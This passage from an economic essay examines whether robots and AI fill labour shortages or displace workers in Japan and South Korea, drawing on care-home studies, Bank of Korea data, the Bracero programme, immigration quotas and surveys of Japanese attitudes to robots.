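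A later paper by the same three economists, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, followed homes over several years. Employment and staff retention again rose with robot adoption, most clearly for non-regular care workers and for monitoring robots. Staff spent more of their effort on tasks that need human contact, and the quality of care was better. The paper reports these findings as associations with adoption, and its claims about cause are more cautious.

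For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright spent months in a care home in Kanagawa Prefecture, watching staff try out three machines. They soon stopped using Hug, which lifted residents out of bed, because wheeling it from room to room made it slower than lifting by hand. Pepper, a humanoid robot, led exercise sessions, but residents joined in only when a carer stood next to it and did the movements. Paro, a furry robot seal, was popular, but one resident became so attached to it that staff had to keep watch. Staff had to move and clean all three machines, switch them on, explain them to residents, supervise them and put them away.

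Robots, then, made extra work for the carers and took up time they could have spent talking with residents. Wright also worried that robots would make care work simpler and worse paid, so that homes could run on less-trained staff. He noted that only about 10% of the more than 9,000 care institutions in a 2019 national survey had introduced any robots.

These findings can be reconciled because Eggleston and colleagues counted people on the payroll, while Wright watched what people did all day. If robots create work, a home that uses them may well need another part-timer, which would appear in the statistics as robots raising employment. A rise in staff numbers eases the worry about dismissals, but it does not show whether the robots saved any labour.

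The type of machine matters too. A bed sensor saves a night worker from walking round to check on people who are asleep, and it needs little attention once installed. This fits the finding that monitoring robots had the strongest link with employment and retention. A lifting machine has to be in the right room at the right moment, and someone has to gather an audience for a talking robot. Wright's account also covers the robots' first months of use, when staff knew them least. One home cannot show what happens on average, but the averages include machines that ended up in cupboards, and Wright's account explains how that happens.

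Staffing rules make it hard to tell from either study what care homes would do if they were free to choose. Japanese nursing homes must have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, so a home with 60 residents needs 20 however good its sensors are. In April 2024 the government began to let some private care homes operate with 0.9 staff for every three residents if they use such technology and can show that care has not got worse. A home with 60 residents could then run on 18 staff, so an owner who cannot recruit could legally leave two posts empty, and an owner with 20 carers could let two go. The older studies cover a period when the law prevented most such layoffs.

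### First jobs

When an employer stops hiring instead of dismissing staff, people who do not yet have a job lose out. Neither the factory research nor the care research focused on them.

Economists at the Bank of Korea used records from South Korea's national pension scheme to track employment by age and industry. They reported in October 2025 that people aged 15 to 29 held 211,000 fewer jobs in July 2025 than in July 2022, and that 208,000 of the lost jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Over the same three years, people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, including 146,000 in highly exposed industries. The number of young workers fell by 11.2% in computer programming and related services, 20.4% in publishing and 23.8% in information services. The economists found little effect on wages.

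The bank's explanation was that AI replaces the work of beginners but helps experienced people with theirs. A new programmer or researcher spends much of the day on well-defined tasks that follow textbook rules, while a senior one has to decide what is worth doing, deal with clients and notice when something is wrong. The economists described this as technological change that favours senior workers. Young people's employment held up better in work where AI helps people more than it replaces them.

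South Korea has fewer people in their twenties every year, so the number of young workers would have fallen even without AI. But a smaller generation would have left fewer young workers in most industries, and the fall was almost entirely in those exposed to AI. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Software and internet firms, which are among the most exposed to AI, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. South Korean employers had also been turning away from beginners for years before ChatGPT existed. An earlier Bank of Korea paper found that the share of recruitment aimed at experienced people rose from 17.3% in 2009 to 37.6% in 2021. People without experience had about a 1.4% chance of finding a regular job in a given month, compared with 2.7% for people with experience.

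AI has probably strengthened a habit employers already had. It is unclear how much of the 208,000 is due to AI, and the timing alone is not enough to tell.

Japan's graduates are doing much better. Of those who wanted a job on leaving university in spring 2025, 98% had one by 1 April, according to the government's yearly survey. Japanese firms mostly hire graduates in one batch each spring and train them afterwards, so they care less about whether a beginner is useful in the first year. This may protect young people in Japan for some time, but it would also hide early signs of change, because a firm that needs fewer beginners can take a smaller batch the next year.

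Even in Japan, which has more job openings than graduates to fill them, there are too few of the jobs many graduates want. Recruit Works Institute, which published the estimate of 11 million missing workers, found about 1.7 openings for each job-seeking student graduating in 2026. Firms with fewer than 300 employees had about nine openings per applicant, while firms with 5,000 or more had only about one for every three applicants. The shortage is in small firms, so a young person turned away by a large one may have applied where workers were not scarce.

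A country short of young people can still shut them out of first jobs, and South Korea seems to have done so to some extent. In February 2025 its statistics office counted 504,000 people aged 15 to 29 who were neither working nor looking for work and said they were resting. At the same time, employers in shipbuilding and farming were recruiting abroad. Skills and location explain some of this mismatch, but pay and status explain much more. Graduates who trained for office careers and cannot find office jobs do not necessarily take jobs such as welding.

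Not hiring beginners can also cause a later shortage of experienced workers. An accountancy firm that stops hiring trainees in 2026 will have no accountants with ten years' experience in 2036. When its senior staff retire, it will truthfully report that it cannot find replacements. If it then buys AI to do their work, a survey would count the AI as filling a vacancy.

### Humanoid robots at Hyundai

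In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group presented a version of the humanoid robot Atlas for factory work. Atlas is made by Boston Dynamics, a robotics company the group owns. Hyundai planned to have the capacity to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. It also planned to start using Atlas in 2028 at its plant in the US state of Georgia, first to sort parts for the assembly line and from about 2030 to assemble components.

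The union at Hyundai's South Korean plants responded within weeks. It announced in its newsletter that no such robot would enter a workplace without an agreement between the union and management. It calculated that running one position around the clock takes three workers at 100 million won a year each, or 300 million won in all, while a robot costs only its upkeep after the purchase. The union also expected Hyundai to move production from South Korea to Georgia and leave the domestic plants short of work.

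That argument is not about a shortage of workers, and Hyundai has little trouble filling jobs. When it advertised 400 production jobs in 2023, its first such recruitment in ten years, so many people tried to apply that the website could not handle the traffic. The jobs are secure and well paid. Under Acemoglu and Restrepo's condition, wages this high can be enough to make a machine worth buying.

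Hyundai could still bring in robots without dismissing any of its regular workers, because many are close to the retirement age of 60 and robots could take over their posts as they leave. The applicants who jammed the website would then lose out. The union represents people who already have jobs, and in 2025 it asked for the retirement age to rise to as much as 64. That would keep its members at work for longer and leave fewer openings for young applicants, with or without robots.

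Mandatory retirement ages make it harder to tell which vacancies come from a shortage of workers. If a 60-year-old wants to stay but the rules require them to leave, a robot that takes over the job is not filling a gap caused by the shortage. Some vacancies in ageing countries arise this way.

Atlas is also due to start work in Georgia rather than Ulsan, where Hyundai has its largest Korean plants. One reason may be that the Georgia plant is new and has no union to consult. If so, Hyundai would be introducing the robot where it faces the least resistance, even though South Korea is ageing faster than the United States.

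### Telling a filled vacancy from a displacement

Employers generally say they install machines because of a worker shortage, so researchers need measures that do not depend on employers' accounts. Vacancies before a machine arrives, dismissals afterwards, and the hiring of newcomers would provide most of the evidence needed.

#### Vacancies before adoption

A claim that a machine filled an empty post needs evidence that the post was empty. Job advertisements and employment office records can show whether the employer tried to hire, for how long and at what pay. Pay matters because an employer who offers less than the going rate can have trouble hiring even when workers are available. If a warehouse advertised for six months at the local average wage and found nobody, that is good evidence of a shortage, but two weeks of advertising at the legal minimum is not.

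Hyundai's production lines would fail this test, and many Japanese care homes would pass it. The test can also wrongly fail a firm that is planning ahead, because a sensible manager buys a long-lasting machine before workers retire, when the firm has no vacancies. Researchers can allow for this by comparing the number of workers who will reach retirement age during the machine's life with the number of jobs the machine will do. If eight people are due to retire and the machine does the work of five, the firm is probably planning ahead. If only one is due to retire, it is replacing people.

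#### Dismissals after adoption

Counting dismissals is the weakest of the three tests in these countries. Japanese and South Korean law makes it hard to dismiss regular employees, so few employers do it for any reason. Instead, they offer early retirement, transfer people to distant branches, cut overtime or let temporary contracts run out, so a company could halve its workforce without dismissing anyone.

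A better measure is everyone who leaves within two or three years, compared with departures at similar employers that did not buy the machine. It has to include part-timers, fixed-term staff and agency workers, who may be on another firm's books, because these groups are the easiest to let go. They were also the group that grew in the nursing home studies, which is the best evidence so far that care robots have not displaced staff. For factories, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito measured employment across whole industries and areas, so a worker who moved from one plant to another did not count as a loss. That is the right way to judge the effect on a region, but it can miss harm to particular people.

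#### Hiring of newcomers

Suppose a firm has 100 employees, four of whom retire each year, and it has been hiring four beginners a year to replace them. It then buys AI software and hires only one beginner a year. After ten years it has 70 employees, although it has dismissed nobody and the software has taken over only vacant posts.

Whether the software displaced anyone depends on how many people wanted the jobs. If only one person applied each year, the software filled 30 posts that nobody wanted. If 40 people applied each year, the firm turned away 30 people it would once have hired. The firm's records of staff and departures would be identical in both cases, so only the number of applicants can distinguish them.

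Researchers therefore need to know how many people apply for each entry-level job and what happens to those who are turned away. Where applicants are hard to count, researchers can compare how many people under 30 are hired with how many are looking for work. In a country with a shrinking young population, hiring can fall by a tenth without making work harder to find if the number of job seekers has also fallen by a tenth. If hiring falls faster than the number of job seekers, and young people who want the work cannot get it, machines or something else is pushing them out.

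The Bank of Korea's figures come closest to meeting this test, and they point towards displacement in office industries exposed to AI. But they do not include applicants and cannot separate the effect of AI from the longer trend towards hiring experienced people. Comparing firms in the same industry that did and did not adopt AI, before and after adoption, would help with both problems if researchers also had the firms' recruitment records.

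## Robots or immigrants as answers to the shortage

The number of people available for a job depends partly on immigration law. Suppose a restaurant in a small Japanese town gets no Japanese applicants and three Vietnamese ones. If the government would have given one of the three a visa, a machine there would be doing a job that a person could have filled.

Immigration is the main alternative to machines in ageing countries, and the choice affects more than how the work gets done. A foreign carer in a nursing home fills a role as well as doing its tasks, and she rents a flat and shops in the town. If a robot does those tasks instead, no person fills the role.

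### How each answer weakens the case for the other

In the earlier example, a machine cost 4.0 million yen a year for a full post and a worker cost 3.6 million. If foreign applicants will work for 3.6 million, the firm hires them. If the government keeps them out and the firm would have to offer 4.2 million to attract anyone else, the machine is cheaper. An open border also gives inventors less reason to develop such machines, because it shrinks the market for them.

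Machines in turn reduce the demand for migrants, since an employer who has bought a robot has no job to offer. A factory robot lasts about 12 years, while Japan's main visa for foreign workers in short-staffed industries expires after five. An employer who hires on that visa therefore has to choose again sooner than one who buys a robot.

### The end of the Bracero programme

The best evidence on how far restricting migration speeds up mechanisation comes from American farms. From 1942, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American employers hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, for a season at a time. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year, nearly all of them to farms. The US government raised the wage farmers had to pay braceros in 1962 and ended the programme on 31 December 1964. The government's stated aim was to improve pay and employment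 for American farm workers.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, gathered archive records of how many braceros worked in each state and compared states by how much they relied on them in 1955. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros made up more than 20% of seasonal farm workers, and about a third on average. The other states had either a small share of braceros, 3–4% on average, or none.

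After 1964, farm wages in the six states rose at about the same rate as in states with few braceros, and more slowly than in states with none, which suggests that having fewer workers did not raise pay. The number of American seasonal workers in the six states did not rise relative to the others either. Border Patrol arrests of Mexicans barely increased over the next few years, so farmers do not seem to have rehired the same workers illegally.

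Failing to find an effect does not prove there was none, but the study's estimates are precise enough to reject two predictions of its model. The model predicts that losing a third of the workforce raises wages by about 13% if farmers change nothing else, and by about 3% if they can buy more equipment but cannot change their methods or crops.

Farmers had changed their methods and crops. Machines that roughly doubled the tomatoes each worker could harvest had existed since the late 1950s, but few growers used them until the braceros left. California's growers then adopted them very quickly, while Ohio, which had almost no braceros, had no comparable jump. Machines for cotton and sugar beet also spread more in the states that lost more workers, though cotton was already 78% machine-picked by 1964 and the sugar beet data cover only one year after the programme ended. No comparable machines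 existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery or pickling cucumbers. Output of those crops fell and stayed lower in the states that had relied on braceros.

An older study of winter melons reached a different conclusion about wages. According to Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017), a blog post summarising the study, the end of the programme raised melon workers' wages by 67% and multiplied domestic employment by 2.5, while production fell by 23%. Both results could be right, because melons had no harvesting machine, so growers who carried on had to pay more, and a wage jump in one small crop would hardly change a state's average farm wage. Restricting migration may therefore help the remaining workers most where no machine can replace them, but it would also reduce output.

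#### Patents

Clemens and colleagues mostly studied machines that farmers could already buy. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, asked whether the loss of workers also led people to invent new machines. He searched the text of American harvesting and mowing patents and matched 2,563 of them, from 1948 to 1985, to 16 crops. In 1964, foreigners' share of seasonal work ranged from 2% in tobacco to 55% in lettuce.

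After the programme ended, patents hardly changed for crops with few foreign workers but jumped for the others. Each additional percentage point of foreign labour before the change was associated with 3.3% more patents a year afterwards, or 2.3% when patents are weighted by how often later patents cite them. A crop with a foreign labour share one standard deviation higher, about 16 percentage points, gained nearly three patents a year, compared with the previous average of four per crop.

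The effect peaked within three or four years, so some inventors probably had designs nearly ready. But it lasted for at least 15 years, which suggests that inventors then designed new machines. San also checked whether the crops with many foreign workers happened to be those where invention was about to speed up anyway. He used each crop's distance from Mexico and the number of Mexicans living in the counties that grew it in 1940 to predict its reliance on foreign labour, and the estimates were similar or larger.

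More patents did not always lead to larger harvests, however. Lettuce had the highest share of foreign workers, yet its output fell in the states that had used braceros, and decades later people still cut most heads of lettuce by hand. The new machines also did not make up for farm owners' loss of workers. In the participating states, farm values fell more in counties that had relied more on foreign labour.

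#### Factories

Ethan Lewis, one of the three economists behind the Bracero study, had earlier studied the arrival of workers in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique* (2005). The paper used government surveys from 1988 and 1993, each covering about 10,000 factories, to see which of 17 technologies, such as robots and automated inspection, the factories used. In cities where the ratio of less-skilled workers to others was ten percentage points higher, a typical worker's plant used about half a technology fewer, on a base of six. Some plants in cities where less-skilled labour grew quickly gave up machines they had been using.

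Immigrants might have gone to cities whose industries needed little machinery. To address this, Lewis used immigrants' tendency to settle where people from their country already lived, which has little to do with how factories operate, and the effect became stronger. A later version, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis, 2011), reports that plants in cities with faster immigration started out with automation plans similar to those of plants elsewhere, but then adopted significantly less machinery per unit of output.

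Machines and immigrants have not always competed. *People and Machines*, a study of American manufacturing from 1860 to 1930 by Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada, found that until about 1890, new equipment made low-skilled workers more useful, so employers who bought machines wanted more of these workers.

All this evidence is American, and most of it concerns machines that already worked when labour became scarce. Japanese factories are like the tomato growers, because they can buy robots that do the job. Restaurants and care homes are closer to the lettuce growers. If Japan closes its border to cooks and carers, the Bracero evidence suggests there would be fewer restaurant meals and less care in the short run. It also suggests there would be more patents for kitchen and care robots, and perhaps better machines later.

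### Japan's ceilings

Japan had about 4.125 million foreign residents at the end of 2025, over 356,000 more than a year earlier, according to DW. They made up about 3.4% of the population. In August 2025, a study group under the justice minister compared Japan with the OECD countries, where the average is 10% or more, and wrote that Japanese society was becoming hard to imagine without foreign workers. The labour ministry counted about 2.57 million foreign workers that October.

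Japan created the specified skilled worker visa in 2019 for industries short of staff. Type 1 allows a stay of up to five years. Type 2 is for more advanced skills, and holders can renew it without limit, so it can lead to permanent residence. Of the 390,296 people who held the visa at the end of 2025, only 7,955 had type 2, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Specified Skilled Workers Hit Record 390,296* (2026).

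The Star's *Japan eyes capping foreign workers at 426,000 under new training system* (2025) reports that another 449,000 people were in Japan as technical interns in June 2025. The intern programme was meant to teach skills but mainly supplied cheap labour, and it effectively tied each intern to one employer. Thousands disappeared from their workplaces. According to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, a new training scheme will replace the programme in April 2027 and give workers the right to change employer after one to two years.

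In January 2026 the government decided to accept up to 1,231,900 people through the two routes by the end of March 2029, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Accept Up to 1.23 M. Foreign Workers through FY 2028* (2026). That leaves a good deal of room for growth, since there were about 782,000 type 1 workers and interns in June 2025. The limits for each field, from the Immigration Services Agency's planning table, include these:

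| Field | Specified skilled workers, limit set in 2024 | Specified skilled workers, limit set in 2026 | New training scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 173,300 | 199,500 | 119,700 |
| Food and drink manufacturing | 139,000 | 133,500 | 61,400 |
| Care | 135,000 | 126,900 | 33,800 |
| Construction | 80,000 | 76,000 | 123,500 |
| Agriculture | 78,000 | 73,300 | 26,300 |
| Restaurants | 53,000 | 50,000 | 5,300 |
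| Shipbuilding | 36,000 | 23,400 | 13,500 |
| All fields | 820,000 | 805,700 | 426,200 |

The total limit for specified skilled workers fell by less than 2%, but only because the government raised the limits for industrial products and aviation and added three new fields. The other 14 fields together lost 57,600 places, about 9%.

The agency calculates these limits in a way that makes machines and migrants direct substitutes. Officials estimate the shortage of workers in each field in March 2029. They then subtract the number of workers that higher productivity will make unnecessary and the number that employers can recruit in Japan. The remainder is the number of foreigners to accept. If officials expect sensors and software to do the work of 10,000 more carers, the limit for care falls by 10,000.

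Officials subtract the expected labour savings when they set the limit on foreign workers, years before anyone knows whether those savings will arrive. Members of the agency's expert panel asked for objective, standardised measures of productivity and for checks on whether earlier estimates came true. They also warned officials not to set unrealistic productivity targets, according to the agency's follow-up paper. If the machines save less work than officials assumed, the limit will be too low and employers will still be short of workers.

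#### Restaurants reach the limit

Restaurants were the first to run into the new limits. On 27 March 2026 the agency said that there had been about 46,000 type 1 restaurant workers in February and that it expected the number to pass 50,000 around May. From 13 April it stopped accepting new applications from abroad and, with some exceptions, from foreigners in Japan who wanted to switch to the visa. Restaurant workers already on the visa could still change jobs within the field. If the limit had stayed at the 53,000 set in 2024, it would have lasted perhaps two months longer at that rate of growth.

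*Regional Eateries Hit Hard by Halt on New Foreign Worker Admissions* (2026), a Nippon.com news report, says the halt was hurting provincial restaurants by November. The government had already planned an exception. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to restart accepting foreign workers for meal services* (2026) reports that admissions will resume in April 2027, as an emergency measure, for kitchens that serve hospitals, welfare facilities and schools. Hospital meals are more essential than restaurants, and officials chose to admit cooks instead of waiting for robots.

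#### The government's line

When Sanae Takaichi ran for the leadership of the ruling party in September 2025, she was cautious about limiting foreign workers, according to Jiji Press' *LDP Leader Candidate Koizumi Calls for Curbs on Foreign Labor* (2025). As prime minister, she has moved towards limits. In July 2026 her government said it would study how to manage foreigners' share of the population (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to study 'quantitative management' of foreign residents*, 2026). It plans to decide by the end of March 2027 how many foreigners may live and work in Japan (Ziegler, *Japans Regierung prüft eine Obergrenze für die Einwanderung von Ausländern*, 2026). The minutes of a ministers' meeting in July 2026 list other measures already under way, including stricter visa checks and a procedure for revoking the permanent residence of people who do not pay their taxes.

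In November 2026 Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister responsible for policy on foreigners, called for a lower long-term cap on foreign workers because, she argued, AI will soon be able to take over many tasks (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Ministerin für Ausländerpolitik fordert niedrigere Obergrenze für die Aufnahme ausländischer Arbeitskräfte*). AI makes this restriction look feasible, but it does not seem to be her main reason for wanting fewer foreigners. At her first press conference as minister, she had already said that crime, disruptive behaviour and misuse of public services by some foreigners made citizens anxious and resentful, according to FCCJ (2026), the magazine of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan.

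Nearly two thirds of firms in Japan that already employ foreigners expect operational problems if the government limits admissions, according to *Fast zwei Drittel der Unternehmen in Japan fürchten Folgen ohne weitere Zuwanderung* (Ziegler, 2026).

### South Korea's quotas

South Korea has admitted less-skilled foreign workers mainly through its Employment Permit System since 2004. Employers must advertise a job to Koreans first and can apply for a foreign worker only if nobody suitable takes it. The government recruits workers through agreements with other Asian countries, sets a quota for each industry, and limits how often workers can change employer. Workers can stay for up to four years and ten months, then leave and return for a second period, but they cannot bring their families.

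The government sets the quota every year, so it can follow the economy more closely than Japan's five-year limits do. The quota rose from 69,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2023 and a record 165,000 in 2024, then fell to 130,000 in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026. Employers used only about half of the 2024 quota, so the overall limit did not cause their vacancies that year, though it may have done so in particular industries.

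In manufacturing, the system is mainly for firms with fewer than 300 employees, so most large South Korean manufacturers cannot use it. Hyundai cannot staff its assembly lines with these workers, while a small foundry can hire them but often cannot afford a robot. Robots and migrants therefore compete less directly in South Korea than the theory suggests, because few firms can choose freely between them. The government has promoted both. In the same year as the record quota, it adopted a plan to have one million robots in use by 2030.

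### The case for admitting people

The development economist Lant Pritchett argues against the robot option in *People Over Robots*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs. Employers in rich countries say they cannot find lorry drivers, and firms spend large sums on self-driving lorries. Many people elsewhere could do this work and would be glad to, but the law stops them from coming. In his view, these restrictions cause the shortage, and some of the world's best engineers are therefore working to save ordinary labour, which is plentiful worldwide.

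Pritchett argues that choosing machines over migrants causes two losses. The engineers who build the machines could have worked on problems that more workers would not solve, such as diseases. And the people kept out stay poor, because someone who moves from a poor country to a rich one can often earn several times as much for the same work. The rich country's statistics do not include the people harmed in this way. Rather than citizenship for everyone, he proposes schemes in which people come to work for a fixed period and then go home, so that voters can accept the labour without having to agree on who should become a citizen.

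San's results support the first part of Pritchett's argument, since closing the border did redirect invention towards saving labour, but they do not show that this was a waste. A tomato harvester made in 1966 was also useful to farmers in countries that never had braceros, and a care robot designed for Japan might help old people in countries too poor or too aged to hire enough carers. Pritchett's argument applies more strongly to machines that only match what a willing worker could do than to machines that do the work better or more safely.

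### The case for limits

Governments and voters who prefer limits usually have reasons that Pritchett's sums leave out.

Cohesion is the reason Japanese ministers give most often. People may value a shared language, familiar customs and trust among neighbours, and may be willing to give something up to keep them. Unseen Japan's *What Japan Thinks* (2026) analysed 382 comments on X about the restaurant visa freeze and found almost unanimous agreement that Japan should have fewer restaurants rather than more foreign workers. Commenters on X in Japan lean to the right, so the comments are weak evidence of what the whole population thinks. But they show that some people who object to immigration understand what they would lose and accept it.

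The Bracero evidence gives less support to concerns about wages. Excluding Mexican workers did not measurably raise American farm workers' pay, because growers bought machines or changed crops. Some supporters of immigration limits see the machines as the benefit. Open Borders, a website that campaigns for free migration, quotes their argument that migrant labour delays mechanisation. A country that wants higher productivity might choose to keep labour scarce, though the workers it meant to protect may not share in the gain.

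The objection that immigration is permanent is harder to answer. A government can stop subsidising robots, but it cannot easily send home people who have lived in the country for twenty years and raised children there. Japan's Type 1 visas, which have a five-year limit, are meant to avoid this problem, as are Pritchett's fixed-term schemes. But under strict rotation, employers lose workers as soon as they are good at the job, and workers whose right to stay depends on an employer are easy to exploit, as happened in the intern programme.

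Ishin, the ruling party's coalition partner, has pressed the government to manage the number of foreigners, but in its June 2026 proposals it also asked officials to take care that stricter rules do not shut out people who contribute to the economy.

### Robots as a way to avoid immigration

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson thinks Japan's enthusiasm for robots is partly about keeping foreigners out. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), she examines Innovation 25, a 2007 government plan that imagined a fictional family living with a household robot in 2025. In her reading, the robot would do housework and caring that might otherwise require a foreign worker, and so preserve both the traditional family and an ethnically Japanese nation. Robots also have no foreign culture or memories of Japan's wars in Asia. To show how differently officials treat robots and foreigners, she notes that in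 2010 a Japanese city gave Paro, the robot seal, an honorary entry in a household register, a record otherwise reserved for Japanese nationals.

Onoda's remarks in 2026 fit this reading well, but the record between 2007 and 2026 fits it less well. The labour ministry counted about 486,000 foreign workers in 2008, a year after Innovation 25, and more than five times as many in 2025. No household robot like the one in the plan had arrived by then, and governments that promoted robots also admitted foreign workers while insisting that they had no immigration policy. Robertson may be right about what officials hoped for, but employers still hired from abroad. Robots could have more influence on migration now, because the government has started to include expected productivity gains when it sets limits on foreign workers.

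### Where the two answers do not compete

Makers of industrial products have Japan's largest quota for foreign workers, 319,200 under the two schemes, even though factories use most of the country's robots. Machines weld and paint while people load parts, inspect and pack. This division of work is consistent with the earlier finding that cheaper robots were associated with more jobs in Japanese industries.

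Care will probably need both robots and immigrants. Immigration limits allow 160,700 foreign carers by 2029, while the government expects to be short of 570,000 care workers in 2040. The care robots planned for this decade won't take over lifting and bathing, and James Wright's fieldwork suggests that staff will also have to look after the machines. Robots could also make it easier to employ migrants. Translation software can help a Filipino carer talk to residents and write records in Japanese, and sensors can replace some of the judgements that take new carers years to learn.

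Neither robots nor immigration seems to be enough alone. Toshihiro Menju, an expert on Japanese immigration policy, told DW that robots and more working women could not fully make up for the shortage. Immigration could not either, at the current rate. The official projection, in which Japan loses 11.4 million people of working age between 2025 and 2040, already assumes that the foreign population grows by a little under 140,000 a year. If it grew by 356,000 a year instead, and everyone in the extra group were of working age, Japan would have about 3.2 million more people of working age in 2040 than projected, which would cover 28% of the loss.

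Immigration also depends on other countries having young people to spare. Vietnam, the largest source of Japan's foreign workers, had a total fertility rate of 1.91 in 2024, which is below replacement level. This will have little effect on the number of young workers before 2040, because Vietnamese people who turn 25 that year were born in 2015. Rising wages at home may reduce emigration sooner. South Korea sent miners and nurses to West Germany in the 1960s and 1970s and was recruiting foreign workers itself by the 1990s.

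Birth rates remain high in much of Africa, so Pritchett's claim that the world has plenty of workers will hold for decades. But migration moves workers between countries without adding to the world's total. If births fall below replacement nearly everywhere, migration will only affect which countries are short of people, and the choice left will mainly be between using machines and getting less work done.

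### When a border makes a post empty

Incremental substitution starts with an unfilled job, and the restaurant freeze shows how limits on hiring foreigners can leave a job unfilled. Before 13 April 2026, a restaurant owner could hire a qualified foreigner who wanted the job, but after that date the owner had to turn the same applicant away. If the owner then bought a serving robot, a survey would record that a machine had filled a labour shortage, and the local job centre would have no record of the rejected applicant.

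The previous section's test, which compares the number of jobs with the number of applicants, therefore needs to count more people. Researchers could add refused visa applicants and people who have passed the visa's skills and language tests but are still waiting for a place. Where many qualified people are waiting, the machine is doing a job that the law kept them from taking. The test would then distinguish Japan's restaurants from a remote village that would struggle to attract workers from any country, and from South Korean employers who left quota places unused.

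In the restaurant case, the owner turned to a robot because of the limit, whereas under Onoda's proposal the government would lower the limit because it expects AI to do the work. AI would then have displaced the people kept out, even if it never learned to do the work. Whether or not those people have a moral claim to the jobs, a government that shuts out willing workers in favour of machines is partly responsible for the shortage.

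## Whether Japanese culture favours robots

Japan may turn to robots for reasons besides wages, visas and the price of machines. Many Japanese and foreign writers say that Japanese people accept robots more readily than others do. If so, Japan is a poor guide to other ageing countries, where families might refuse a robot carer that a Japanese family would accept. Otherwise, Japan shows what a shortage of workers does anywhere, and Italy or Spain could follow the same path a few years later.

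### The reasons people give

According to Green Shinto's *Robot animism* (2019), Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created Astro Boy, Japan's best-known fictional robot, said the Japanese accept robots because they see people, insects, rocks and robots as parts of one world. He described this attitude as "simply quiet acceptance".

Most explanations start from animism, the belief that things other than people can have a spirit or soul. It exists in Buddhism but is stronger in Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, whose followers worship mountains, trees and rocks, as the writer Frederik Schodt explains in a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *Robots, rice, and kami in Japan* (2022). The anthropologist Tadao Umesao extended the idea to machines in a 1973 speech at a design congress in Kyoto. He said that as cities spread over the countryside, the gods had moved into buildings, machines and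 tools. His evidence was that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and offered rice cakes to their telephones and televisions. Ten years later Takuji Okuno, another anthropologist, called this attitude "techno-animism". The philosopher Makoto Kureha's *日本人とロボット* (2021) traces this history to argue against the idea.

Naho Kitano, a social scientist at Waseda University, gave one of the fullest versions of the argument that Japanese culture favours robots in *'Rinri'* (2006). In her account, a tool acquires a spirit by working alongside its owner, which is why some people take worn-out tools to a temple or shrine to be burned. In December 2005 the company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for safety and for the success of the robot industry. Kitano combines this belief with *rinri* (ethics), which she understands as keeping harmony among people who each know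 their place. A robot that serves its owner well could have a place too. She expected this to ease the acceptance of autonomous robots, but in her account a robot has its spirit only while its owner is using it, so the argument suits a household helper better than a machine that works unattended.

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, argued in 2006 that the Japanese enjoy having robots around partly because Shinto treats the whole world as sacred, robots included. Other writers try to explain why Western people are wary of robots. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) reviews the argument that Judaism, Christianity and Islam forbid idols, so a believer may feel that building a machine in the human image usurps God's role. The technology investor Joi Ito, in an essay reproduced by Green Shinto, also points to the West's history of industrial slavery.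 His essay calls Shinto the official religion of Japan, but Shinto has not had that status since the 1940s.

Fiction may also help explain Japanese attitudes to robots. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots rebel, and Hollywood has retold that story many times. The Japanese comic hero Astro Boy, by contrast, fights crime and injustice, even though the scientist who built him to replace a son rejected him. The Waseda roboticist Atsuo Takanishi, whose laboratory helped develop Kiyomori, attributes Japanese attitudes to comics, religion and *karakuri*, clockwork dolls made from the 17th century onwards that served tea or shot arrows.

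The remaining reason is that workers in Japan had less cause to fear losing their jobs to robots. Japanese companies that brought in robots usually retrained the workers for other posts, whereas American companies more often dismissed them. Miyanaga, in *Popularity of Robots in Japan*, reports that Japanese sociologists generally attributed the acceptance of factory robots to working conditions. This explanation does not depend on any special feeling for robots, so it would apply to any country that protected its workers in the same way. Kureha suggests that lifetime employment may have mattered more than attitudes, and that as it disappears, new robots could meet resistance that the old ones did not.

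### What people say when asked

For *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) gave a questionnaire to 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. The Japanese were not particularly positive about robots, although the researchers had expected them to be. They were more worried than the other two groups about the influence of robots on society.

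The earlier sample was tiny, so the team surveyed 467 people from seven countries for *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007). They used the same questionnaire, in which people rate 14 statements from 1 to 5. It measures unease about interacting with robots, about robots' social influence and about emotions in those interactions. A higher score means a more negative attitude.

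| Country | People | Share from Aibo fan groups | Interaction | Social influence | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

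This survey gives some support to the claim that Japanese culture favours robots, although people often cite it as proof that the Japanese do not love them. The researchers concluded that the Japanese are concerned about robots' effect on society and especially about emotions. But the Japanese were clearly less negative about interacting with robots than the Germans and the Chinese, and about level with the Americans and the British. They were also less negative than the Germans about robots' social influence. Japan had the most negative score on emotions, but only its gap with Germany was statistically significant, and barely so. The survey does rule out the idea that the Japanese are far more positive than everyone else, since the Americans had the least negative scores on both interaction and social influence.

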